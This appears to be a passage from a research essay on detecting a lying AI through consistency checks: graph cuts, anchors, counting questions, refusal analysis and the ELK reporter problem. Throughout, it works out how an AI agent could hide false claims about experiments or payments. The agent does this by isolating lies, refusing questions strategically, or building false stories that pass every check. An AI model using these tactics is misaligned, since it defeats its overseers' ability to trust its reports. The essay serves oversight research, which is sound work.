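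The usual approximation for this threshold, ln N/d, is accurate only when the degree d is much larger than ln N. For 1,000 questions of degree 10, it gives 0.69, while solving N(1 − p)^d = 1 directly gives 0.50. At that lower rate, an average of one question is still isolated. For a 95% chance that no question is isolated, p must be about 0.63, which means checking roughly 3,100 relations.

Poor expansion does not always raise this threshold. *Band Random Graphs* proves that it is still ln N/d when the questions are arranged in a ring and each may have relations with many of its nearest neighbours on both sides. If each question has 50 neighbours on either side, a list must omit 2,550 relations to separate a long block from the rest, but only 100 to isolate one question. In the simple ring, a list with 90% of the relations still leaves about 100 separate pieces, averaging ten questions each.

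The checker can do better by choosing deliberately which relations to check. It could pick 1,500 relations so that every question is in exactly three, which leaves no question isolated. A tree of 999 relations would connect all 1,000 questions but, like the chain in the previous section, could miss hundreds of lies once the checker tolerates one contradiction. To allow for honest contradictions, the chosen relations must approximately preserve the number of contradictions that each lie set produces.

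### Preserving the count for every lie set

Graph theorists call a division of a graph into two groups a cut, and the number of edges between the groups is its value. When one group is the lie set, this value is the number of contradictions. A theorem of David Karger, which Benczúr and Karger (2018), in *Randomized Approximation Schemes for Cuts and Flows in Capacitated Graphs*, restate, covers all the cuts at once. Suppose the checker lists each relation independently with probability p, and the expected number of listed relations in every cut is more than

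3(c + 2) ln N / η².

Then with probability at least 1 − 1/N^c, the number of listed relations in every cut is within a fraction η of its expected value. A liar who has studied the list can therefore gain very little from it. If a lie set produces 1,000 contradictions in the full graph, p is 0.1 and η is 1/2, the list will include between 50 and 150 of them.

With 1,000 questions, η = 1/2 and c = 1, the condition requires every cut to have at least 249 listed relations on average, including the cut around a single question. At degree 10, a single question has only 10 relations, so the condition fails even if the checker lists all of them, and the theorem gives no guarantee. With a million questions of degree 10,000, each cut needs about 500 listed relations on average, and a checking rate of 5% is enough.

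Uniform sampling wastes checks when some parts of the graph are much denser than others. In the graph with two clusters of 500 questions, a random list of 2.8% of all the relations misses all five relations between the clusters 87% of the time. When that happens, a liar who knows it can falsify a whole cluster without breaking any listed relation.

Benczúr and Karger solve this by sampling relations according to their strength. The strength of a relation is the largest k for which both its questions belong to a group that can't be split without cutting at least k relations. The relations between the clusters have strength 5, and those within a cluster have strength 499. The checker lists each relation with a probability inversely proportional to its strength, and gives more weight to contradictions in relations it was less likely to list. On the order of N ln N/η² relations are then enough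 to preserve every cut to within a fraction η, however many relations the graph has.

A checker with no tolerance needs only one listed relation in each cut. *Perfect Matchings in Õ(n^{1.5}) Time in Regular Bipartite Graphs* (2009) applies the theorem to this weaker goal and shows that it is enough to list each relation with a probability of the order of ln N divided by its strength. At twice that probability, the checker lists all five relations between the clusters and 2.8% of those within them, about 6,900 altogether. Almost certainly, every lie set except the complete flip then breaks a listed relation. This list is the same length as the uniform list that usually missed all five relations between the clusters.

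A spectral sparsifier is a smaller weighted graph that preserves more than the cuts. Whatever numbers we assign to the questions, it keeps nearly the same total when the squared differences between related questions' numbers are summed over all relations. *Spectral Sparsification via Bounded-Independence Sampling* (2020) explains that this sum is the value of a cut when every number is 0 or 1. If we assign 1 to each false answer and 0 to each true one, the sum is therefore the number of contradictions.

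*Graph Sparsification by Effective Resistances* (2008) builds sparsifiers by treating each edge as an electrical resistor. If each relation has a resistance of one ohm, the resistance between two related questions is high when few other routes connect them. In the two-cluster graph, it is about 0.2 ohms across a relation between the clusters and 0.004 ohms across one within a cluster, so sampling relations in proportion to resistance favours the five that join the clusters. *Towards Resistance Sparsifiers* (2015) reports that every graph has a spectral sparsifier with on the order of N/η² edges, and that in general no smaller order is enough.

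A random graph of degree 10 is close to this minimum. Suppose that all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 questions had a relation, and the checker used only 5,000 of them, forming a random graph of degree 10. The eigenvalue bound from the previous section implies that every lie set would produce at least 40% of the contradictions expected from a 1% sample. The checker can therefore use far fewer relations than a dense graph contains, but the number of checks still grows with the number of questions. Each relation involves only two questions, so catching a liar who knows which relations will be checked takes at least 500 checks for 1,000 questions.

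### Asking how many claims are true

A checker can avoid this limit by creating relations that each involve many questions. Suppose there are 40 unrelated claims, 20 of them true. To make a list, the checker tosses a coin for each claim to decide whether to include it, so the list has about 20 claims. It makes 40 lists this way and asks the speaker how many claims on each list are true. Each count must equal the number of claims on that list that the speaker called true when asked about them individually.

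Each claim appears in about half the lists, so a speaker who lies about one claim must also give false counts for those 20 lists to stay consistent. That makes 21 false answers out of 80, or 26%. The claims are otherwise unrelated, so without the lists the speaker would have needed only one false answer.

Two lies can cancel if the liar denies a true claim and affirms a false one. The count then stays correct on any list that contains both claims or neither, but on average half the lists contain exactly one. Whatever set of claims the liar falsifies, each list has at least an even chance of requiring a false count, because once the coin tosses for all but one of those claims are fixed, at most one outcome of the last toss can leave the count unchanged.

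A liar who knows the lists in advance can get by with somewhat fewer false answers by choosing the second claim carefully. Among 20 candidates, the best second claim typically differs from the first on about 14 of the 40 lists. The story then needs about 16 false answers, or 20% of the total, and larger combinations of claims usually need more. An error bound of 10% would still rule the story out, but only if it holds for these 80 answers, so training would need to cover questions of this type.

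Questions joined by "and" and "or" have a similar effect. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) takes two forecasting questions, P and Q, and adds "P and Q" and "P or Q". If a speaker lies about P but answers Q truthfully, exactly one of the added answers must also be false to stay consistent: the "and" answer if Q is true, or the "or" answer if Q is false. To avoid strange combinations, the researchers had a language model score how relevant the paired questions were to each other. They then used another model call to reject any set that lacked the intended logical relation.

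The main problem with counting questions is that honest models miscount. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested 16 models on tasks such as counting the positive reviews in a list. It used only items that every model in a comparison set had classified correctly when given them one at a time. Success fell slightly between about 20 and 100 items and clearly above 200, and no model reached 20% at 2,000 items. With fewer than 50 items, success was above 60% on every task except arithmetic, but that still leaves room for many errors. Shorter claims probably wouldn't help much, because adding enough irrelevant text to more than double each item's length made little difference.

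*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) also found that models had more trouble finding and combining the relevant items than labelling them. The benchmark gives a score of 0.75 to a count that is off by one. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but a single lie also produces an error of one. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that small errors like this were the most common, and that exact counting broke down abruptly at a limit that depended on the format. One model could count up to 89 letters when they were separated by commas, but only 19 when they were separated by section signs.

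Despite these errors, the lists can still expose an uncovered lie. An honest speaker who miscounts 10% of the 40 lists produces about four mismatches, while a lie about one claim produces about 20. Even at a miscount rate of 30%, the honest speaker produces about 12 mismatches and the liar more than 20. Covered lies are harder to expose. At a miscount rate of 40%, an honest speaker gives about 16 false answers, as many as the liar needs for the best consistent story, so any error bound that allows the honest speaker also allows the liar.

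Shorter lists reduce miscounting but also weaken the check. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) found that when models count step by step and make few errors, the error rate grows roughly in proportion to the number of items. Halving the lists to ten claims would roughly halve the miscounts, but each claim would appear in only a quarter of the lists, and hiding one lie would take about ten false counts instead of 20. A model could also count its earlier answers by writing code, which would remove most honest mistakes. But code would make false counts just as easy to produce, and the checker would depend entirely on the error bound to exclude them.

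If the checker can establish a count independently, that count is an anchor for every claim it covers. In the experiment example, an accurate total of the days the machine was busy would expose a lie about any one of those days, unless the liar also told an opposite lie about another day. With enough such counts, the checker can also identify the false answers. For a single lie among 1,000 claims, ten counts suffice if the checker halves the list each time. *Group Testing* (2019) describes the general problem, in which each test gives the number of faulty items in a group. It reports that finding k faulty items this way takes fewer tests, by a factor of about log k, than when each test shows only whether the group contains any.

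## Where can a lie stay consistent with everything around it?

An anchor limits a liar even when it is many relations away from the important question. Suppose again that every answer is yes or no and every relation is two-way. If the liar answers question v falsely, the lie set contains v but no anchor, since the checker would catch a false answer at an anchor. As on the paths in the previous section, every chain from v to an anchor must contain at least one broken relation.

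Chains that share no relations break in different places, so k such chains force at least k contradictions. By Menger's theorem, proved in 1927, if k is the largest number of chains from v to the anchors that share no relations, then removing some set of k relations cuts v off from every anchor. Graph theorists call the smallest such set a minimum cut. The liar can answer everything on v's side of the cut falsely and everything on the other side truthfully, which leaves exactly k contradictions. The size of the minimum cut is therefore the fewest contradictions that a lie about v can leave.

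In the experiment example, let Bill again be the only anchor, thanks to the provider's invoice.

| Question | Chains to Bill that share no relation | Fewest contradictions | A lie set that leaves only these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Run–Machine–Bill | 1 | Run, File, Figures |
| File | File–Run–Machine–Bill | 1 | File, Figures |
| Figures | Figures–File–Run–Machine–Bill | 1 | Figures |
| Machine | Machine–Bill and Machine–Log–Bill | 2 | Machine, Run, File, Figures |
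| Log | Log–Bill and Log–Machine–Bill | 2 | Log |

Run has two-way relations with File and Machine, but the chain through File ends at Figures without reaching the invoice. Only the relation with Machine counts, so the agent could lie about Run and create only one contradiction.

The minimum cut is never larger than the number of relations that include v, since the liar can always lie about v alone. In some graphs it is much smaller. The next table covers the graphs from the earlier sections, with one anchor far from the lie. In the clustered graphs, the anchor is in a different cluster.

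| Graph | Typical number of relations at v | Fewest contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 |
| Wrapped grid | 4 | 4 |
| Two clusters of 500 | 499 | 5 |
| 100 clusters of ten | 9 | 2 |
| Random, degree 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the random graph, one anchor anywhere gives every other question the highest possible value, and more anchors help only at the questions they settle directly. In the graph with two clusters, a second anchor in the liar's own cluster raises the minimum number of contradictions from 5 to 499, because the liar can no longer falsify the whole cluster.

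### Where lies are safe

A lie about v passes whenever the minimum cut is no larger than the checker's tolerance. Such a cut is easiest to find around a question with only one relation. Figures is such a question, so a lie about it can produce at most one contradiction, however many anchors there are elsewhere.

A lie can also be safe in a region where each question has many relations but few of them lead out. For example, a company may see a subcontractor's work only through a monthly total. The subcontractor's timesheets, emails and progress reports may agree with each other in thousands of ways. If someone invented them all together, a checker who compares them will find nothing wrong, and only the total can contradict them.

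If no anchor is connected to a region, the minimum cut is zero. An agent's account of its own reasoning may be such a region. The agent can say which options it considered, in what order, and why it rejected each one, and these answers constrain each other. But if every chain leads only to the agent's other statements, a false account can be fully consistent.

Some facts left no trace that could serve as an anchor. In the experiment example, the question Doubt is whether the agent expected the experiment to fail, and nobody recorded what it expected. A checker can sometimes create a relation for such a question by looking at what the agent did. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares the probabilities that a language model states with its actions. Suppose an agent gives many experiments the same 80% chance of success, but sets aside extra time mostly for those that later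 fail. Its actions then contain information about the outcome that its stated probability does not, and a nearly rational agent that believed the stated figure could not act this way. The test needs many cases, so it could show that an agent's stated expectations are generally unreliable without showing what it expected in a particular experiment.

### Refusing to answer

Yudkowsky's liar, who cited confidential negotiations, used refusals as well as false statements. A refusal can't contradict anything, so it removes a question from the graph along with all its relations. A vague answer has much the same effect, since "some time last week" agrees with a log entry for any day of that week.

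The liar now wants the smallest set of questions whose removal separates v from every anchor, called a minimum vertex cut. Refusing to answer an anchor doesn't help, because the checker already knows the answer. If v has no direct relation with an anchor, then by another version of Menger's theorem, the number of refusals needed equals the largest number of chains from v to the anchors that share no questions between v and the anchors. In the experiment example, one refusal is enough. The agent says the machine's schedule is confidential, lies about Run, File and Figures, and contradicts nothing.

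Refusals help a liar most when many chains pass through the same question. Suppose 40 claims about a project connect to outside records only through the question of who the client was. Each claim has its own relation to that question, and the question has 40 relations to the client's records. Lying about all 40 claims while naming the client truthfully would leave 40 contradictions, but declining to name the client leaves none. In the random graph of degree 10, a liar can always isolate v by refusing to answer its ten neighbours. If k chains share no intermediate questions, each needs its own refusal or contradiction, so a liar who mixes the two still needs at least k in total.

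Research on controlled query evaluation studies how databases can keep secrets, including when a refusal reveals information. In this approach, a system protects confidential facts by refusing some questions or changing some answers (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies*). Withholding only the secret fact often fails, because a questioner can infer it from related facts. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* makes this point about databases and aims for a stronger standard, full deniability, under which the other answers reveal nothing about the protected data. Someone keeping a secret therefore also has to block the inferences that lead to it.

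Refusals can also reveal the secret. Suppose three employees earn a total of 90,000 dollars, and a database refuses any question whose answer would reveal someone's salary. A user who knows the total asks for the highest salary, and the database refuses. If the highest salary were more than 30,000, the answer would leave open who earned what, so the refusal shows that all three earn exactly 30,000. The lecture slides *Query Auditing* describe a remedy called simulatable auditing, in which the system decides whether to refuse using only the questions and the earlier answers. The user can then predict each refusal, so it reveals nothing more about the data.

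A liar who refuses only when the truth would be damaging makes the same mistake as the salary database. If the agent discusses the machine's schedule only on days when it ran its experiments and calls it confidential on other days, a checker who compares the days will notice. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) describes a criterion under which a secret is safe only if the system would give the same answers if there were no secret. Biskup and Weibert require protection even when the questioner knows the list of possible secrets and the rule for refusing. By these standards, the agent would have to refuse the same questions on days when it had nothing to hide.

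Honest speakers also refuse questions, so a checker needs to know roughly how often and where. If an honest speaker refuses 2% of questions at random, the chance that it refuses all ten neighbours of a particular question is about 1 in 10^17. For Run, where refusing Machine is enough, the chance is 2%. But real refusals cluster by topic. An assistant working for a hospital may properly refuse every question about one patient, which would cut off a whole region without any intent to deceive.

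A checker can treat an answer as unverified whenever refusals separate it from all the anchors, without guessing at motives. This removes much of the benefit of refusing, because a liar usually needs the checker to believe the false answer, while someone keeping a secret only needs the checker to remain unsure. *Secret-Keeping in Question Answering* (2023) suggests that omission works better than lying because people can check a false statement against another source but can't check what they were never told.

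### Could the checker work out the answer without asking?

If a chain of two-way relations leads from an anchor to v, the checker could follow it and deduce the true answer, which seems to make consistency tests unnecessary. They are unnecessary in the experiment example, where the company should just read its invoice. The invoice shows no charge, which means the machine was idle, so the agent didn't run the experiment.

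Consistency tests become useful when the checker can't find a chain of relations from a question to an anchor. In a random graph of degree 10 with a million questions, two typical questions are about seven relations apart, and more than five million chains of that length start from each question. A checker with the whole graph on a computer can easily find a short chain, but one who has to think of each question and work out its relations one at a time may never reach an anchor. That checker can still make the local and random checks described earlier, because they need to find only one broken relation rather than every link in a chain.

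Sometimes a checker can recognise a relation once someone points it out but could not have found it alone. If a speaker says that a 600-digit number is prime, a checker probably can't find its factors. But if the speaker has elsewhere given that number as the product of two smaller ones, anyone who compares the two answers can confirm the contradiction by multiplying. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to look for such pairs.

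Other relations rule out some answers without determining the right one. Suppose the checker knows that Ben worked the afternoon and that Ana and Ben worked different shifts. It can't deduce whether Ana worked the morning or the night, but it can reject a claim that she worked the afternoon. It would miss a lie that moved her from the morning to the night. A chain of just two such relations may rule out nothing. If Carla's shift is known but Ben's isn't, and the only rule is that Ben's shift differs from both Ana's and Carla's, Ana could have worked any shift. Menger's theorem still gives the number of chains, but that number no longer determines how many contradictions a lie must create.

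### A false account that agrees with every anchor

The hardest case for a checker is a complete false story that fits everything it can observe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check its answers. In its thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

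The developers train the reporter on cases that people understand well enough to label correctly. Two kinds of reporter could do well on these cases. A direct translator converts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever people are right. They differ when a thief has tampered with the camera so skilfully that nobody could tell from the video. In that case, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

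Three questions show why an anchor doesn't help here: is the diamond there, is the camera showing the real room, and does the picture show a diamond? The third answer is an anchor, since anyone can look at the picture. One relation connects all three answers: if the camera is showing the real room, the picture must match what is there. After the theft, the true answers are no, no and yes, but the human simulator answers yes to all three. Both sets of answers satisfy the relation and agree with the anchor. A relation among three answers can hold even when two of them are false, as in Christiano's example of counting primes.

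A second camera helps if the thief missed it, because its picture shows an empty pedestal that the false story has to explain. If the thief tampered with both cameras, the story needs one more false answer but still contradicts nothing. Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to rely on them. A sufficiently capable system might defeat them all, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

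The false story can even seem more plausible than the truth, because people normally expect cameras to work. A checker who chose the more plausible of two consistent accounts would therefore usually choose the human simulator's. A system can learn to tell such a story without any plan to deceive, simply because training rewarded it for saying what people would believe.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this worry for an evaluator who rewards the answers it thinks are right. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally will learn to reproduce its judgements. If it makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, training that doesn't favour some equally capable systems over others may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.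 The second result doesn't establish how likely this is, and it leaves room for training methods that look inside the system or favour some kinds of computation over others.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get around this problem by telling a model during training how good the oversight of each answer is, in the hope that it will later answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. ARC objected to a similar idea in 2022 because the model may instead learn to predict what evaluators of each quality would say. It could then behave badly when asked about a quality of evaluator that was absent from its training data.

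### Consistency checks and their counterexamples

A human simulator makes each answer fit the evidence in a single case, so a checker might do better by comparing many cases. For example, two attempted thefts may be almost identical except that tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other. It is suspicious if the reporter mentions only the tampering a person could see. These comparisons add relations between regions of the question graph that would otherwise be separate.

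In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a vault's AI stops a robber from taking the diamond in 1% of cases. In another 1%, tampering makes the diamond look safe. When the AI repeatedly accesses a certain location in its memory, the predictor raises the chance of tampering to 49%, because it has learned that this access often corrupts the camera. People notice the memory access but don't understand it, so they still put the chance at 1%.

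The diamond looks safe in about 50% of these cases. A person would then think tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so a reporter that imitates people reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a successful defence in another 25%. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain why the diamond looks safe. If the two events were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a successful defence in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, which is consistent with independence. A checker can therefore look for explanations that are reported together less often than independence predicts, without knowing in any single case whether the diamond is there.

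Christiano and colleagues also describe how a bad reporter could pass consistency checks. It starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for correlations that would seem suspicious, and adjusts the answers to remove them. This requires information about where people's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor many times to get it might take more work than honest translation. But a model only twice as large as the model of the human might find enough of the errors, while the predictor could be a trillion times larger. This shortcut would miss methods of tampering that only the full predictor can represent, so checks aimed at those methods might still favour honesty. They call the general argument for cheating "very far from watertight".

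This gives consistency checks a different purpose than in the graphs of two-way relations, where a check worked because no small false story could satisfy it. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false story can always satisfy the checks, since otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth. They hope that finding and maintaining the false story will take more computation than telling the truth, so that penalising computation during training will produce an honest reporter. This could work even if the minimum cut is zero, but it depends on facts about computation that nobody has established.

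Several counterexamples in *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), involve stories that pass every check. One group of proposals rewarded a reporter for answers that another AI could use. A dishonest reporter could hide a code in its answers to questions that people can't settle, so some proposals required all the answers to be consistent. ARC replied that some facts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, may be unconnected to any other answer. A checker can leave out obviously irrelevant questions, but where tampering is possible, the observations also leave many relevant questions open, including whether tampering took place.

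Another proposal tested the reporter by changing the predictor's state. The developers would make the smallest change that altered the reporter's answer to one question, rerun the rest of the prediction, and ask people whether the other answers now made sense. ARC described a reporter that checks one part of the predictor for signs of such a change. When it detects one, it interprets the change as a coded description of the imagined situation and answers with what a person would believe in that situation. Its answers pass every consistency test but are unrelated to the predictor's information about the vault.

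Some entrants suggested training several reporters and keeping those that agreed with each other. If training tends to produce human simulators, this method favours them, because they all imitate the same human beliefs and so can agree even where those beliefs are wrong.

A related problem appears in experiments with real models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches, without using any correct answers, for true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that a model can predict from each other. On one comparison task, this method reached 80% accuracy, while people scored about 60%. But when the researchers defined the better poems as those that mentioned the sun, it did no better than guessing. Labels based on that preference were as consistent as any others, but the preference wasn't natural to the model.

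In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods on maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution. The methods performed worse when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. On political statements, most methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked which statements were factually correct. No method was reliable, even when combined with training on easier questions that had known answers. The models in these experiments weren't trying to hide what they knew, yet consistency alone did not distinguish the truth from other ways of dividing the statements.

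### Finding weak regions and strengthening them

When the relations are two-way, a checker that knows the graph can find the safe places for a lie before asking anything. It can model each relation as a pipe that carries up to one unit of water in either direction, then compute the maximum flow from v to the anchors. This flow equals the size of the minimum cut, and standard algorithms find both quickly. The cut's size is the number of contradictions the liar would leave, and its location shows which region the liar would falsify.

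A checker may also want to limit the number of lies across the whole graph. *Active Semi-Supervised Learning using Submodular Functions* (Guillory and Bilmes, 2012) studies a measure that does this, though it was developed for predicting unknown labels from a few known ones. Here, the measure Ψ is the smallest ratio of boundary relations to questions in any region that contains no anchor. A speaker who leaves at most b contradictions can tell at most b/Ψ lies. Unlike the earlier limit of b/h, this one needs no exception for the complete flip. On the ring, extra anchors don't raise the minimum cut above two, but an anchor at every tenth question makes Ψ equal to 2/9, so a liar who leaves two contradictions can tell at most nine lies.

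John, Meierhans and Probst Gutenberg (2026), in *An Approximation Algorithm for Graph Label Selection*, use a flow to test whether Ψ reaches a target τ. Every question sends out τ units, each relation carries at most one unit, and the anchors absorb any amount. All the flow can reach the anchors exactly when every region without an anchor has at least τ boundary relations per question. If some of the flow can't reach them, the minimum cut identifies a region with fewer than τ.

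Choosing the best places for a limited number of anchors is much harder. Guillory and Bilmes prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it exactly on all large graphs in reasonable time. Their proof uses graphs in which every question has three relations. To guarantee three contradictions per lie in such a graph, the checker must anchor at least one end of every relation, because false answers at both ends could agree with each other. This requires anchoring at least half the questions.

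For less ambitious targets, Guillory and Bilmes add anchors one at a time, choosing the most useful each time. With 1,000 questions and a target of one contradiction per lie, this takes at most about eight times the smallest possible number of anchors. John and colleagues give the first method with a proven guarantee for a fixed number of anchors, and show how choosing one at a time can go wrong. Suppose nine of ten questions are each related only to the tenth, and we can anchor nine. Choosing one at a time would start with the central question, because it looks most useful. One outer question is then left unanchored, and a lie about it produces only one contradiction. If we anchor the nine outer questions instead, a lie about the central one produces nine contradictions.

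Even a rough knowledge of the graph helps the checker place anchors. In the ring of 100 clusters of ten, putting one anchor in each cluster raises the minimum number of contradictions a lie can cause from two to nine. If the checker places the same 100 anchors at random, about 35 clusters will have none, and a liar can falsify every answer in one of those clusters while causing only two contradictions. The number pattern behind λ₂, described earlier, can guide the first few anchors. In the graph with two clusters, its numbers are positive in one cluster and negative in the other, so the checker can use the signs to place an anchor in each.

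New relations also help if they cross the weak cut. In the experiment example, more relations among Run, File and Figures would not stop the agent from falsifying all three. But if the company has the machine's log record the name of every results file, File and Log gain a two-way relation, and Run gains a second chain to the invoice through them. A lie about Run then leaves at least two contradictions, and separating Run from the invoice takes two refusals. Figures still has only one relation. Bill has only two, so while it is the only anchor, no question's minimum cut can exceed two. If the company also looks on the machine for the results file, File becomes an anchor and the minimum cut for Machine rises to three.

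When a fact will leave no trace, the checker has to act before the event. A company that wants to know what an agent expected can ask for a forecast before the experiment starts and store it where the agent can't change it. The agent could still lie in the forecast, but it would have to lie without knowing the result, and the company could compare many forecasts with what the agent did next.

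## Do implications, multi-step arguments and probabilities spread lies as well?

Few facts determine each other in both directions, as two-way relations require. Many are linked only by implications, such as the one from Run to Data in the experiment example. A speaker breaks an implication only by affirming the premise and denying the conclusion, so whether one lie requires another depends on the true answers. If premise and conclusion are both true, a speaker who denies the conclusion must also deny the premise to stay consistent. If both are false, a speaker who affirms the premise must also affirm the conclusion. If the premise is false and the conclusion true, the speaker can lie about either one alone, but lying about both breaks the implication.

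To stay consistent, a liar who denies a truth must therefore also deny every truth that implies it, directly or through a chain of implications, and a liar who affirms a falsehood must also affirm every falsehood it implies.

Suppose an AI agent made 300 payments from a company's account in March. Each payment implies that the agent had access to the account, so an agent that denies having had access must also deny all 300 payments. But an agent that never had access can claim that it did without telling another lie, because having access doesn't imply making any payment.

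A single payment, by contrast, tends to take more lies to invent than to hide. The payment implies that the account was open, that someone had approved the sum and that the recipient's details were on file. An agent that invents a payment has to affirm all of these, including any that are false. But none of them implies that the payment took place, so an agent that hides a real payment can deny it and tell the truth about the rest. The same tends to be true of other events, which favours an agent that wants to conceal sabotage. Traces can increase the number of lies needed to hide an event. If only the payment could have produced a certain log entry, the entry implies the payment, so an agent that denies the payment must deny the entry too.

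A computer can find all the forced lies by starting at the first one and following the implications, backwards from a denied truth or forwards from an affirmed falsehood. This is called a reachability search, and it takes time roughly proportional to the number of relations. When every relation is an implication between two yes-or-no questions, the lies it finds are also enough to remove every contradiction, so their number is exactly m(q), the size of the smallest consistent lie set that includes question q.

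The direction of implications also determines which anchors can expose a lie. Even if the company knows for certain that the dataset was on the machine, that can't expose a false yes to Run, though knowing that the dataset was missing would. When a speaker denies a truth, the only useful anchors are known truths that imply it. By Menger's theorem for one-way links, the fewest contradictions the denial can leave equals the largest number of chains of implications from those anchors to the denied truth, where no two chains share a relation.

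If every relation in the random graph of 1,000 questions with ten relations each becomes an implication, an isolated lie breaks 2.5 relations on average instead of ten. This assumes that half the true answers are yes and that each implication's direction is chosen at random wherever the truth allows either. About 56 questions have no relation that a lie would break, so a speaker can lie about any one of them even if the checker compares every pair of related answers. For another 20 or so, a speaker needs only a few more lies to cover the first. For each of the remaining 920, a lie that leaves no contradiction still takes about 460 false answers. With two-way relations, a tolerance of nine contradictions still excluded every lie short of the complete flip, but with implications, a tolerance of two allows an isolated lie about any one of more than half the questions.

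### Conclusions with several premises

Most reasoning combines premises. A log may show that someone used account 17 to open a file, and a staff list may show that account 17 belongs to Ana. Together they imply that someone used Ana's account to open the file, though neither implies it alone. A derivation here is a set of true premises that together imply a conclusion. To deny the conclusion, a liar must deny at least one premise in every derivation of it. The liar can choose which premise to deny, and will normally choose the one with the least independent support.

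If the derivations share no premises at any level, denying the conclusion takes one lie plus, for each derivation, the number of lies needed to deny whichever premise takes the fewest. A conclusion with six derivations takes seven lies to deny if each derivation contains a premise that nothing else supports. If every premise instead had six separate derivations of its own, each resting on unsupported premises, the total would be 1 + 6 × 7 = 43 lies. It would fall back to seven if each of the six original derivations contained one unsupported premise. Adding derivations makes a conclusion harder to deny, but lengthening them only gives the liar more premises to choose from.

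When derivations share premises, one denial can defeat several at once. The liar then needs to deny only a minimum hitting set, the smallest set of premises that includes at least one from each derivation. Derivations that share no premises each need their own denial, so the number of such derivations is a lower limit on the number of denials. The minimum can be higher, as when three derivations use the premises A and B, B and C, and C and A. Any two of these share a premise, so the lower limit is one, but no premise belongs to all three, so the liar needs two denials.

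The checker gets little protection from the fact that finding a minimum hitting set is NP-complete, which Richard Karp proved in 1972. A liar can repeatedly deny whichever premise appears in the most remaining derivations. For six derivations, this never takes more than 2.45 times the minimum number of denials, and that factor grows only with the logarithm of the number of derivations. The same difficulty means that the checker can't in general compute exactly how many lies it would take to deny a conclusion.

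### When six pieces of evidence are really one

Suppose the logs of six machines show that an agent opened a confidential file on Tuesday. Each log implies this only if its times are right. If all six machines take the time from one server, the agent can say that the server's clock was a day fast. It then needs only two false answers, one about the file and one about the clock, to explain away all six logs. If each machine keeps its own time, the agent needs at least seven false answers, one about the file and one about each clock. An error bound of 0.5% on 1,000 questions allows five false answers, so the agent can stay within the bound only if the machines share a clock.

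The checker may have overlooked the clock as a premise. Its graph would then show six derivations with nothing in common, and the checker would conclude that the lie requires seven false answers when it requires only two.

An AI can support a claim with many pieces of evidence that look separate but come from one source, and a judge who counts them separately will be too confident. UK AISI therefore lists the independence of evidence among its open problems. It asks how to recognise independent evidence in practice, which may work differently for experimental databases than for abstract argument. It also asks which formal definition of independence the theorems about oversight need, for which topics that definition holds, and whether methods such as debate could themselves settle disputes about independence. Human judges make the problem worse because they tend to share the same biases.

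Sharing no premise is weaker than independence. If six people misremember a date because they all read the same wrong newspaper report, their statements have no common premise but their errors have a common cause. A liar who wants to deny six true statements has to tell six lies, but an honest system can get all six wrong through one mistake. Counting separate derivations therefore helps against a speaker who can give only a few false answers, but it doesn't measure how likely six agreeing answers are to be right.

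### Checking the premises directly

If a false conclusion needs many false premises, the checker can look for them. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study a single AI that reports the result of a long computation involving many human judgements. They call the computation robust if the result stays the same whenever no more than a certain share of those judgements is wrong. A false result then requires more than that share to be wrong, so random checks can expose it. If the share is 5%, 59 checks will find a wrong judgement at least 95% of the time. Each check takes more work than comparing two of the AI's answers, because a person has to establish the right judgement, which in effect gives the checker a new anchor.

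This fails when the result depends on every judgement, as in Chen, Kalai and Xi's example of a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. They suggest adding redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This again works only to the extent that the errors are independent.

Uniform spot checks also waste effort when some premises matter more than others. Suppose a conclusion needs one key premise and a majority of 99 others, of which the speaker affirms 66. A liar can falsify the key premise alone, and checking one of the 67 affirmed premises at random will find that lie only 1.5% of the time. A better rule, from the debate protocol of Li and colleagues, gives each premise a weight. The weights are chosen so that every set of lies that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and the sum of all the weights,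 ρ, is as small as possible. If the lies could overturn the conclusion, a checker that picks a premise with probability proportional to its weight finds a lie with probability at least 1/ρ.

In this example, the key premise gets a weight of 1. Each of the 66 others gets 1/17, because at least 17 of them would have to be false to overturn the majority. The total is about 4.9, so the checker finds a lie at least 20% of the time, however the speaker lies. For a conclusion that needs all of its n premises, ρ is n, and no rule for choosing a premise guarantees more than a 1/n chance of finding a lie.

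### A flaw that neither side can find

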